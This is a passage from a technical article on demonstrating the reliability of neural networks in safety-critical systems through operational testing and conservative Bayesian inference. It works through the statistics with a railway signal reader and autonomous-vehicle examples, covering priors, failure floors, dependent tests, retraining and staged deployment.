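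Dong and colleagues intend their estimate partly as prior knowledge for a later Bayesian assessment. The upper bound would then serve as the prior bound ε, but 97.5 per cent is too high for the prior confidence θ, because it applies only if all the side-claims hold. An assessor who is 80 per cent sure of them can claim a θ of at least 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.78. Even that would be hard to defend for the Siemens points, because the classifier got 1.8 per cent of the test points wrong, which leaves little reason to believe that its failure probability is below 0.5 per cent.

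## Updating the claim with operational tests

The calculations below assume that the network does not change during the operational tests, that the demands are independent draws from the operational profile, and that the log records every failure.

### What testing alone can show

The simplest argument uses no prior belief. A network with failure probability p gets through n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers choose n so that this probability is at most 5 per cent:

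n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 10⁻³, the network must handle 2,995 demands without a failure. A network with a higher failure probability would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so, so a test with no failures supports the bound of 10⁻³ with 95 per cent confidence. The table shows how the number of demands grows for stricter bounds, and how long one train would take to meet them if it ran day and night and passed 20 signals an hour.

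| Bound on pfd | Clean demands needed | Time for one train |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 6 days |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 14,978 | 1 month |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 1.7 years |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 599 million | 3,400 years |

The second row gives the requirement for the signal reader with a partly dependent backup, and a railway could feasibly run that test. The last row corresponds to one failure in ten million hours, the rate Gleirscher and colleagues allow for missed obstacles.

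American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculate that an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

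Aircraft software has even stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. One copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would still take 114 years. They also calculate that testing can be much quicker when demands are rare. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they can test a million years of operation in about 16 months.

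The signal reader benefits from this too, because a computer can classify stored images far faster than a train passes signals. But each test needs a new, labelled image taken in service, and a thousand trains would take over three years just to photograph the 599 million approaches in the last row.

Engineers also cannot avoid the problem by correcting each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take a long time to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last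 fault needed to reach their aircraft target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe the more practical approach of designing the wider system so that it never needs such reliability from software. British nuclear guidance at the time ruled out assuming a pfd better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

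### Two meanings of 95 per cent confidence

The confidence in these calculations is *classical*, which means that a network that misses the bound would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not give the probability that a network that has passed meets the bound.

Suppose that a supplier's networks come in two kinds. One in ten fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and the other nine fail on slightly more than 1 in 1,000. The railway buys one without knowing which kind it is, and the network passes 2,995 tests. A good network had a 74 per cent chance of passing and a bad one had 5 per cent, so the probability that this one is good is

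0.1 × 0.74 / (0.1 × 0.74 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.62

The classical confidence in the bound of 10⁻³ is 95 per cent, but the probability that the network meets the bound is only 62 per cent. The railway wants to know this probability, called *Bayesian* confidence. Calculating it requires a prior belief, which here is the share of the supplier's networks that are good.

If the test is short compared with the period the claim covers, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini imagine an observer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours. In one of the priors that lead to this conclusion, the observer already put the chance at 46 per cent, so the test added only four percentage points.

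### How a convenient prior can mislead

Analysts who need a complete prior distribution often pick a standard one because it is easy to calculate with. The *uniform* prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With no failures, it gives 95 per cent confidence in a bound of 10⁻³ after 2,994 demands, one fewer than the classical method requires. The *Jeffreys* prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and reaches the same confidence after only about 1,920 demands. This difference comes entirely from the choice of prior, and neither prior describes what anyone believes about the network.

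When a test produces many failures, the choice of prior usually matters little because the data outweigh it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the choice can matter a great deal when there are few or no failures. A standard prior distribution includes assumptions that the assessor never made and could not justify.

The danger is greatest when an assessor combines a real belief with a prior distribution whose shape was chosen for convenience. For example, an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the signal reader's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, and who spreads the other 10 per cent evenly over all values from 10⁻⁴ to 1, reaches 95 per cent confidence in a bound of 10⁻³ after two clean tests. This happens because the seemingly neutral even spread puts half of the doubt on networks that get more than half of all images wrong,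 and two clean tests are enough to rule out most of those. They provide practically no evidence against a network that fails on 2 images in 1,000, which is the realistic worry.

### The worst prior that fits one belief

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem by leaving the shape of the prior open. The assessor states only a prior bound ε and a prior confidence θ:

Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ

Infinitely many prior distributions fit this statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in p_req after the test.

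Let A be the assessor's belief in values of pfd up to p_req, with each value x weighted by its chance of a clean record, (1 − x)ⁿ. Let B be the same for values above p_req. Bayes' rule gives the confidence after n clean demands as A / (A + B), so the worst prior makes A as small and B as large as it can. If ε is below p_req, this takes three steps:

1. The share θ has to lie somewhere between 0 and ε. Networks with a higher pfd are less likely to pass, so A is smallest when the whole share sits at ε.
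2. The share 1 − θ lies above ε. Any part of it between ε and p_req would count towards A, so the worst prior moves all of it above p_req.
3. Networks far above p_req would rarely pass, which would make B small. B is largest when the share sits just above p_req.

The worst prior therefore has only two points, and the confidence after n clean demands is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p_req)ⁿ]

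The two points represent the least favourable reading of what the assessor said, although no real assessor believes that pfd must have one of exactly two values.

The formula is easier to follow when written as odds. The odds that the network meets p_req start at θ to 1 − θ, and each clean demand multiplies them by (1 − ε) / (1 − p_req). With p_req = 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁴, this factor is about 1.0009. An assessor with θ = 0.9 starts at 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence, which takes 830 clean demands. The table gives the number of clean demands needed for other beliefs, with the same p_req.

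| Prior confidence θ | ε = 10⁻⁴ | ε = 5 × 10⁻⁴ | ε = 9 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 830 | 1,494 | 7,466 |
| 0.5 | 3,270 | 5,885 | 29,417 |
| 0.1 | 5,710 | 10,276 | 51,368 |

Only the first two entries in the top row are below the 2,995 demands of the classical test. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the prior reduces the testing needed only if θ is above about 0.56. An assessor with a weaker belief needs more tests than the classical method requires, because the claim is stronger in that it gives a probability that the network is good enough.

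For the signal reader, p_req is 2 × 10⁻⁴. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure of a bound of 10⁻⁴ needs 7,471 failure-free approaches, about half the classical number. One train would make that many in roughly 16 days of continuous running. A network with the pfd of 1.18 × 10⁻⁴ from the earlier example meets the requirement but has only a 41 per cent chance of completing them without a failure. A network that fails on 2 images in 100,000 would have an 86 per cent chance. To demonstrate the requirement, engineers therefore need a network with a pfd considerably below p_req.

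### When the prior bound is too weak

Testing raises confidence more slowly when ε is close to p_req, as the columns of the table show. At ε = 9 × 10⁻⁴, the two points of the worst prior are a network that fails on 9 demands in 10,000 and one that fails on slightly more than 10. Both are almost equally likely to pass a test, so each passed test hardly changes the odds. If ε equals p_req, the two points coincide and the confidence stays at θ however long the test runs.

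If ε is larger than p_req, the guaranteed confidence is zero. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that pfd is at most 0.04, the bound from the example of inputs along a line, and the railway requires a pfd of at most 10⁻³. The assessor's statement is consistent with a prior that puts all its weight above 10⁻³, for instance on 0.002 and 0.05. Testing cannot add weight to values that have none in the prior, so the guaranteed confidence would remain zero even after a billion demands without a failure.

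This is a serious problem for the available robustness evidence. The best result on CIFAR-10 photographs left 34 per cent of the test images without a proof of robustness, and the neighbourhoods around the MNIST training images covered practically none of the pixel cube. Even the cell method's upper bound for the Siemens points, 0.0049, is above 10⁻³. None of these bounds would contribute to a claim of 10⁻³, however confident the assessor was in them.

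A bound of 0.04 does help when the requirement is lenient, though few safety-critical systems have such requirements. If a system could tolerate a failure on 1 demand in 10, an assessor with θ = 0.9 would need 12 demands without a failure, compared with 29 in the classical test.

An assessor with a weak verification bound may have other grounds, such as the record of similar networks, for thinking that the network could be much better than the bound shows. Even a weak belief of this kind is useful. Someone who is only 1 per cent sure that pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ can reach 95 per cent confidence that it is at most 10⁻³ after 8,373 demands without a failure. This is about ten times as many demands as with θ = 0.9, although the initial odds are almost 900 times worse. The increase is so much smaller because the number of demands needed grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the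 belief.

The same evidence often supports several pairs of ε and θ, since an assessor can be surer of a looser bound. An assessor can use the table to choose between them. Someone who starts out 50 per cent sure of a bound of 10⁻⁴ needs 3,270 clean demands, while someone who starts out 90 per cent sure of a bound of 9 × 10⁻⁴ needs 7,466. Moderate confidence from verification in a bound far below p_req can therefore be more useful than high confidence in a bound just below it.

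### What a single failure does

Earlier forms of conservative Bayesian inference covered only tests without failures, which rarely suits a neural network. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to tests with k failures in n demands. A network with pfd x produces a particular record of this kind with probability

xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

After one failure, the likelihood is zero at x = 0, because a perfect network cannot fail. The belief Pr(pfd ≤ 10⁻⁴) = 0.9 allows all of that 90 per cent to be at x = 0. In that case, the failure rules out all the probability the assessor placed on pfd ≤ 10⁻⁴, so confidence in p_req drops to zero and further failure-free tests cannot restore it.

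To avoid this, the assessor needs a justified *floor*, a value that pfd cannot be below. For the signal reader, the floor could be the Bayes error of 10⁻⁵ from images in which a branch hides the lamp. If the railway cut back the branch, the network would perform better, but the floor would no longer be justified.

An argument that the network's probability of failure cannot be below some floor keeps a single failure from reducing the assessor's confidence to zero, because even a good network could then fail. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, the worst prior puts the favourable 90 per cent at 10⁻⁵ and most or all of the remaining 10 per cent at or just above p_req = 10⁻³. A good network is then 100 times less likely than a bad one to fail on a given demand, so one failure divides the odds that the network is good by about 100. If the signal reader handles 830 demands correctly and fails on the next, the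 assessor's confidence falls from 95 to 17 per cent. Returning to 95 per cent takes 5,405 demands in total, including the first 830 and the failure.

| Method, for 95 per cent confidence in 10⁻³ | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Conservative, floor of 10⁻⁵ | 830 | 5,405 |
| Conservative, floor of 10⁻⁶ | 830 | 7,660 |
| Conservative, no floor | 830 | Impossible |

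The conservative rows use θ = 0.9 and ε = 10⁻⁴. One failure removes the advantage of the prior, and the assessor then needs more tests than the classical method requires. The floor made no difference when there were no failures, but now it changes the required number of demands by thousands. Engineers should therefore justify a floor before testing begins, because after a failure they would have a motive to choose a high one.

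### Road tests of autonomous vehicles

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the question from the RAND report, counting each mile as one demand and each death as a failure. They assumed a company aims to make its vehicles 100 times safer than human drivers, which makes ε 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. They set the floor at 10⁻¹⁵ to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a motorway.

If the assessor is 90 per cent sure before road testing that the company has reached its goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough to give 95 per cent confidence that the vehicles are at least as safe as human drivers. This is about a quarter of the 275 million miles that RAND calculated. If the assessor is only 10 per cent sure beforehand, the vehicles need 476 million miles without a death.

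The reduction in test miles comes from a very strong prior belief. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the vehicles are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million test miles to become 95 per cent sure that they are no less safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a belief could rest on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The belief would then apply to the whole vehicle and provide little information about the neural network inside it.

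The comparison reverses if deaths occur during testing. The table lists the miles needed for 95 per cent confidence, with a prior confidence of 90 per cent for the conservative method.

| Deaths observed | Claimed bound per mile | Uniform prior | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 275 million | 69 million |
| 1 | 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 43 | 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

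The claimed bound differs from row to row, so the effect of a single death has to be calculated from the formula. For the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, one death raises the requirement of the conservative method from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. With a floor of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the requirement after one death would be about 920 million miles, so a large part of the increase depends on how often tyres and engines fail catastrophically.

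The study also gives "classical" figures of 243 million miles for one death and 4.97 billion for 43. These match the mileage needed to show that vehicles with the death rates in the second column are safer than human drivers. Showing that the death rate is below the value in the second column is a different test, and it takes about as many miles by the classical method as with the uniform prior. The printed figures therefore make the conservative method look more demanding than it would in a like-for-like comparison.

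Zhao and colleagues argue that the high requirement after 43 deaths serves public safety because it avoids hidden optimism. But the requirement also shows a weakness of using only one prior belief. The observed rate, 43 deaths in 6.4 billion miles, is about 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, which meets the claimed bound. The worst prior gives no weight to rates near that value. It allows only for vehicles that are almost perfect or slightly too dangerous, and 43 deaths are far more likely with the second kind. An assessor who could justify some belief in rates between those two would need fewer miles.

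The method is more practical for modest requirements. Zhao and colleagues also consider vehicles for farms or industrial sites, using the same ε of 10⁻⁴ and bound of 10⁻³ as in the signal reader's table, and note that the necessary testing is feasible.

### Different predictions have different worst cases

In the 2020 framework, Zhao and colleagues list two predictions that an assessor may want instead of confidence in p_req. One is the expected pfd after the test, which is also the probability of failing on the next demand. The other is the probability of handling a given number of future demands without a failure. Each prediction has its own worst prior, and using the wrong one makes the result too optimistic.

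For the same assessor, with θ = 0.9 and ε = 10⁻⁴, after only 100 clean demands, the prior that maximises the expected pfd puts the doubtful 10 per cent at a pfd of about 0.01. Networks that bad raise the average a lot, and some of them still pass 100 tests. If the assessor uses this prior to calculate confidence in a bound of 10⁻³, the answer is 96 per cent and testing can apparently stop. The correct worst case is 91 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes 830 demands. Using the worst-case prior for confidence to calculate the expected pfd is just as harmful, because the expected pfd then appears to be at most 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ when the true worst case is 4.9 × 10⁻⁴.

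The expected failure probability is useful when it feeds into a model of a larger system. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, modelled an underwater robot that turns valves and sometimes enters muddy water, where it may suffer a catastrophic failure. They assumed a prior confidence θ that such a failure is impossible. After n visits to muddy water without one, the expected probability of a catastrophic failure per visit is at most

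(1 − θ) / (θ(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ

For θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻³ for a uniform prior. In a simulation of 49 missions, the method estimated 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ when the true value was 10⁻⁵, so the estimate was conservative, as intended.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the lowest probability, consistent with an assessor's beliefs and the test record, that the software will handle the next m demands without failure. The assessor expresses these beliefs by dividing the range of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) into any number of intervals and giving a probability for each.

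With only two intervals, such as "at most 10⁻⁴" and "more than 10⁻⁴", a single failure reduces the probability that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ to zero, however many successes accompany it. This is because the worst prior places all of the first interval's probability at a pfd of zero, which the failure rules out, and all of the second's close to a pfd of 1. Salako and Muhammad defend this result on the grounds that the assessor's beliefs were too weak to exclude it. The remedy is to add a third interval at the bottom of the range, to which the assessor assigns the probability that the network is almost perfect. This has a similar effect to a floor but doesn't require the assessor to claim that lower values are impossible.

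They compared the method with a uniform prior for the claim that the software has a 99 per cent chance of handling the next 46 demands. They used intervals that end at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 1, and gave each its probability under the uniform prior.

| Failures seen | Demands needed, uniform prior | Demands needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

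The worst case takes about ten times as many demands when there are no failures, and between five and six times as many after one or two. These figures assume an assessor who starts out 99.99 per cent sure that pfd is above 10⁻⁴, as a uniform prior implies. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure that pfd is at or below 10⁻⁴ needs only about 320 failure-free demands for the same claim, rather than 46,861, and the difference is due entirely to what the two believed before the test.

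Once a failure has occurred, the middle interval also limits the claim that testing can support. If the interval ends at y, the guaranteed probability of handling the next m demands can never exceed (1 − y)ᵐ. For 46 demands, this limit is 99.5 per cent with y = 10⁻⁴ and 98.6 per cent with y = 3 × 10⁻⁴, so an assessor whose interval ends at 3 × 10⁻⁴ could never support the 99 per cent claim after a failure.

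## Keeping the claim valid when tests are dependent or the system changes

In service, demands are rarely independent, engineers retrain the network, and logs leave out details. Each of these can make the signal reader look more reliable than it is.

### When one failure makes the next more likely

Suppose a train takes 200 images of each of 50 signals, and the network reads all 10,000 images correctly. If every image counts as a separate trial, the result supports an upper bound on the probability of failure of 3 in 10,000 with 95 per cent classical confidence. But if the network always gets either all images of a signal right or all of them wrong, there were only 50 trials, and the bound is about 6 in 100. Counting each approach to a signal as one demand corrects this. Successive approaches may still be dependent, because fog or a dirty lens can last for many signals.

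Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe such dependence with a model that has two parameters. One is the failure probability per demand, x. The other, λ, is the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, the demands are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in clusters, with long clean stretches between them. The probability of n clean demands in a row is

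(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

where (1 − λ)x / (1 − x) is the probability that a failure follows a success.

A network with a pfd of 10⁻³ and λ = 0.9 fails in runs of ten on average. If its failures were independent, it would have a 5 per cent chance of passing the classical test of 2,995 demands. Because they cluster, the chance is 74 per cent, and the engineers would need about 29,900 failure-free demands to reduce it to 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, a test has to be ten times as long when failures come in runs of ten.

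Engineers seldom know λ, and a clean record cannot reveal it because there are no failures to show a pattern. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor state a degree of doubt, δ, that the demands are positively dependent. The worst prior puts this doubt on a network with a pfd just above p_req and λ = 1, whose first result repeats for ever. Such a network passes a test of any length with probability 1 − p_req. If δ is at most 1 − θ, and the assessor rules out the opposite pattern of alternating failures and successes, the guaranteed confidence is

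θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − p_req)ⁿ + δ(1 − p_req)]

The table uses θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁴ and p_req = 10⁻³, as in the earlier examples.

| Clean demands | Confidence, independence certain | Confidence, 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 4,400 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 15,600 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 37.8% |

With 1 per cent doubt, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes 1,008 demands instead of 830, which is a small increase. But confidence peaks at about 4,400 demands and then falls. Even a good network with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would probably fail at least once in 50,000 demands, so a clean record of that length suggests that something is wrong with the test. The images may all have been easy, or the people or software checking the answers may have overlooked failures. With 5 per cent doubt, confidence never reaches 95 per cent.

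Salako and Zhao give a more extreme example with 100,000 clean tests and ε = 10⁻⁵. An assessor who is certain of independence can claim a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99 per cent confidence. If the assessor has 0.35 per cent doubt about independence, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

#### When independence matters little

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), by the same researchers, argues that assessors never have to decide whether tests are independent. They can include their doubt in the calculation and see whether it changes the conclusion. The paper compares three assessors who start out 60, 63 and 83 per cent sure that the probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻⁴, each with a 5 per cent doubt about positive dependence. For all three, the results with and without that doubt are close at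 first and later diverge, but they stay close longest for the assessor who was 83 per cent sure. Doubt about alternating failures and successes has no visible effect, because a long run without failures is evidence against that pattern.

A few failures can help in the long run. If a network fails once and then succeeds many times, this rules out the worst explanation for a clean record, that the network just repeats its first result. Confidence can then approach certainty, though only after many more demands. But if an assessor believes in positive dependence at least as strongly as in the prior bound, isolated failures reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, and further testing is futile.

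Engineers can do a lot to reduce δ for the signal reader. Because the network always gives the same answer to the same image, any dependence comes from how the engineers collected the images. They can draw test images at random from many months of journeys, although shuffling the images from a single foggy week would not help. They can also add deliberately wrong answers to the log to see whether the checkers notice them.

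### What old evidence is worth after retraining

Retraining changes the network's parameters, so a clean record for the old network does not apply directly to the new one. The record is still useful if the new network is probably no worse. To use it, Zhao and colleagues give the old and new versions separate probabilities of failure on demand (pfd). The assessor has confidence θ that the old pfd is at most ε, and confidence φ that the new pfd is no higher than the old one. If θ and φ add up to more than 1, the worst-case prior consists of three possibilities.

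| Old pfd | New pfd | Share of belief |
|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | θ + φ − 1 |
| p_req | p_req | 1 − θ |
| Floor | p_req | 1 − φ |

In the last row, the old network was nearly perfect and retraining spoiled it. Tests of the old network provide no evidence against this possibility, because a nearly perfect network would pass them, so the evidence has to come from tests of the new network.

The next table shows how many clean demands the new signal reader needs for 95 per cent confidence in 10⁻³, with θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁴ and a floor of 10⁻⁵.

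| Clean demands on the old network | New demands if φ = 99% | New demands if φ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 949 | 1,731 |
| 830 | 240 | 1,449 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 1,469 |
| 50,000 | 3,283 | 5,959 |

If the assessor were certain that the new network was no worse than the old one, every old demand would count in full, and the first 830 would be enough. With φ at 90 per cent, those 830 reduce the number of new demands needed by only about 280.

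The last row seems paradoxical because a better record for the old network means the new one needs more testing. Zhao and colleagues call this effect "too good to be true". A network with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would almost certainly have failed within 50,000 demands, so the old network was probably close to the floor. The worst prior includes such a good old network only in the case where retraining made the new one worse. An assessor with reason to believe that the new network is also very good can avoid this effect by adding that belief to the calculation.

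For road vehicles, Zhao and colleagues start from the 69 million miles without a death that justified the claim for the old version. The new version needs another 19 million such miles if φ is 99 per cent and 170 million if φ is 80 per cent. In the second case, starting afresh with a direct 90 per cent belief that the new version meets its safety goal would take only 69 million miles, so an assessor who can justify that belief should use it.

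Engineers can often support φ cheaply by running both networks on the same images. When the new network fails, either the old one fails too or the two disagree, so

new pfd ≤ old pfd + probability of disagreement

This comparison needs no labels. People can then find out which network is better by labeling only the images on which the two disagree. Suppose the two signal readers disagree on 100 of a million images from service, and the new one is right on 80 of those. It therefore makes 60 fewer errors than the old one across the million images, however many errors they have in common.

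### Moving to a new season or line

The two-rate method also applies when the network stays the same but its environment changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that has driven safely through autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios, such as rain with poor visibility, make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so they take φ = 0.9. They also assume a direct belief of 80 per cent, for each season, that the failure probability per scenario is at most 10⁻⁴.

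They calculate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and that the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates. The ratio is plausible, but some of their confidence levels are higher than their stated beliefs support. For example, without any winter evidence, 200 clean summer scenarios should give 82.7 per cent confidence in a bound of 10⁻³, but they report 84.4 per cent. Recalculating from the stated beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones. The benefit peaks at about 260 summer scenarios, after some 2,200 winter ones, and then declines because of the "too good to be true" effect.

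Going from 9 and 14 per cent to φ = 0.9 also takes judgement, because summer has less rain but may bring situations that winter lacks. The argument works only for a move to easier conditions, so it would not cover a move from summer to winter. If the new environment differs only in how often known conditions occur, it is better to test each condition and reweight the results, because this requires no belief about which environment is safer.

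### Testing, retraining and reassessing

Engineers who find failures will want to correct them by retraining. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, propose concentrating on failures that are likely to occur in use. They define an *operational adversarial example* as an altered image that the network misclassifies and that has a relatively high chance of appearing in service. Some realistic images don't qualify, such as a photograph of a signal behind a fallen tree, because a train will hardly ever encounter that scene.

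The proposal has five steps:

1. Estimate the operational profile and build a set of images that follows it.
2. Select starting images that are common in service and that the network seems likely to misread.
3. Search around each of them for misread images, using the network's own gradients to find errors quickly while keeping the images natural.
4. Retrain the network on the errors, giving more weight to common ones.
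5. Estimate the failure probability of the retrained network, and use the result to adjust the next search.

The engineers repeat steps 2 to 5 until the network is reliable enough. The paper is a research plan without experiments, so it does not show how many rounds this takes or whether the process converges. The paper also does not cover deliberate attacks.

The search in this loop deliberately looks for errors, so counting those errors as if they came from an operational test would make the network look worse than it is. The network would also look better than it is if it were retrained and then tested on the same images.

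Fresh images for every round do not fully solve the problem. If the engineers test up to 20 networks that each just miss the required bound, and accept the first to pass a classical test at 95 per cent confidence, they have a 64 per cent chance of accepting one. They can prevent this by deciding in advance how many rounds to allow and making each test stricter, or by holding a single acceptance test after the last retraining. A safety case should report the failed rounds as well as the successful one.

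### Logs that count failures but not their kind

The signal reader can fail by reading green as red (a false alarm) or red as green (a missed hazard). A log that records only "two failures" does not show which kind they were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) investigates what an assessor can claim from such a log.

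The example is a monitor in an autonomous vehicle that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre, engineers can usually tell from what followed whether that was right. If it brakes, it changes what happens next, so a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. The engineers then have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation. Classifying failures is easier on a railway if engineers can compare the network's readings with the signalling system's record of what each signal showed.

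Let P be the probability of a false alarm on the next demand and Q the probability of a missed hazard, so that pfd = P + Q. The assessor has a prior bound on the pfd and a floor below which it cannot fall. Some assessors can also justify separate floors for P and Q. Salako and Muhammad derive the worst-case confidence for all four combinations of log and floor.

If there are no failures, all four give the same answer. The next table shows what happens when the signal reader misses one red signal, with θ = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁴ and p_req = 10⁻³. The floors always add up to 10⁻⁵.

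| Log | Floors | Demands needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total only | Total, or one for each kind | 5,405 |
| Kind of failure | Total only | Impossible |
| Kind of failure | 5 × 10⁻⁶ for each kind | 6,709 |
| Kind of failure | 10⁻⁷ for missed reds, 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ for false alarms | 11,048 |

In the second row, a single failure of either kind reduces confidence to zero, and no amount of failure-free operation can restore it. A floor on the total allows the possibility that a good network never misses a red signal and that all its failures are false alarms. If so, one missed red proves that the network is not good. A single false alarm has the same effect because the floor also allows a good network whose failures are all missed reds.

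Separate floors remove this possibility, but knowing the kind of failure still counts more heavily against the network than knowing only the total. If good networks hardly ever miss a red signal, a missed red is strong evidence of a bad network. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the prior bound is about 10⁻¹⁰ and each floor is 10⁻¹⁵. After about 900 billion clean classifications and one failure, an assessor who knows the kind of failure needs about ten trillion more clean classifications, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only the total.

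#### Why a conservative method gives an optimistic answer

Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees a worst-case answer only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor supplies. If the log records only the total number of failures, the calculation in effect averages over the possible splits between false alarms and missed hazards, so its answer can be higher than the confidence for the worst split. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible split and using the lowest. For two failures, the splits are two false alarms, one of each, and two missed hazards. If the assessor sets a lower bound only on the total probability of failure, the lowest confidence is zero as soon as there is a failure.

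Learning the kind of failure lowers the worst-case confidence whichever kind it was, because the worst case uses a different prior for each kind. This could not happen with a single prior. The confidence based on the total would then be a weighted average of the confidences for the two kinds, so if a missed red lowered confidence, a false alarm would have to raise it. The zero therefore reflects how little the assessor could rule out beforehand more than it reflects the network.

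A railway should record the type of every failure from the start and justify a floor for each type before testing. If the claim covers only missed red signals, a false alarm would not count against the neural network. Salako and Muhammad's method assumes that every failure in the log is labelled correctly. It also applies only while the software and operating conditions stay the same.

### Earning wider use in stages

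Even with a perfect log, an operator often cannot collect enough evidence before the system enters service. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, formalise the common practice of starting on a small scale and expanding as long as nothing goes wrong. At each stage, they calculate a conservative lower bound on the probability of getting through a limited future period without a failure, rather than trying to show at the outset that the system is safe enough for its whole life. Each stage without a failure then justifies a longer one. Strigini (2023) describes the result as the amount of assured operation staying ahead of the amount observed, while the risk to the whole fleet is contained.

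A simple version of the calculation shows why this works. Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the signal reader will make no errors during the period, and can say nothing about the other 10 per cent. After n demands without a failure, the highest possible chance of a failure in the next stage is as follows.

| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of a failure |
|---|---|
| n | 2.6% |
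| 3n | 4.9% |
| 9n | 7.1% |
| Unlimited | 10% |

These figures do not depend on n. After 1,000 clean demands, the railway can run another 1,000 with at most a 2.6 per cent chance of a failure, then 2,000 more at the same risk, then 4,000. The worst case for the first stage is a network that fails on about 7 images in 10,000, because one that fails much more often would probably have failed already and one that fails much less often would probably survive the next stage too. If the assessor is sure only that pfd is at most one in a million, a stage of 10,000 demands can increase the risk by up to one percentage point.

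The first stage has no earlier running to rely on, so the chance of a failure could be the full 10 per cent, and a driver should check every reading at first. The log can record what the network would have done, so these demands count as evidence without exposing passengers to its errors. The railway also has to decide whether 2.6 per cent per stage is acceptable, which depends on what a failure could cause.

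The calculation counts demands across the whole fleet, because every train carries the same network. A hundred trains therefore collect evidence, and get through the next stage's demands, a hundred times as fast as one. The method assumes that each stage resembles the ones before it. If the trains start running at night or on a new line, or the network is retrained, the assessor has to go back to the two-rate calculation, with a low φ if the new conditions are harder.

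### Monitoring the assumptions in service

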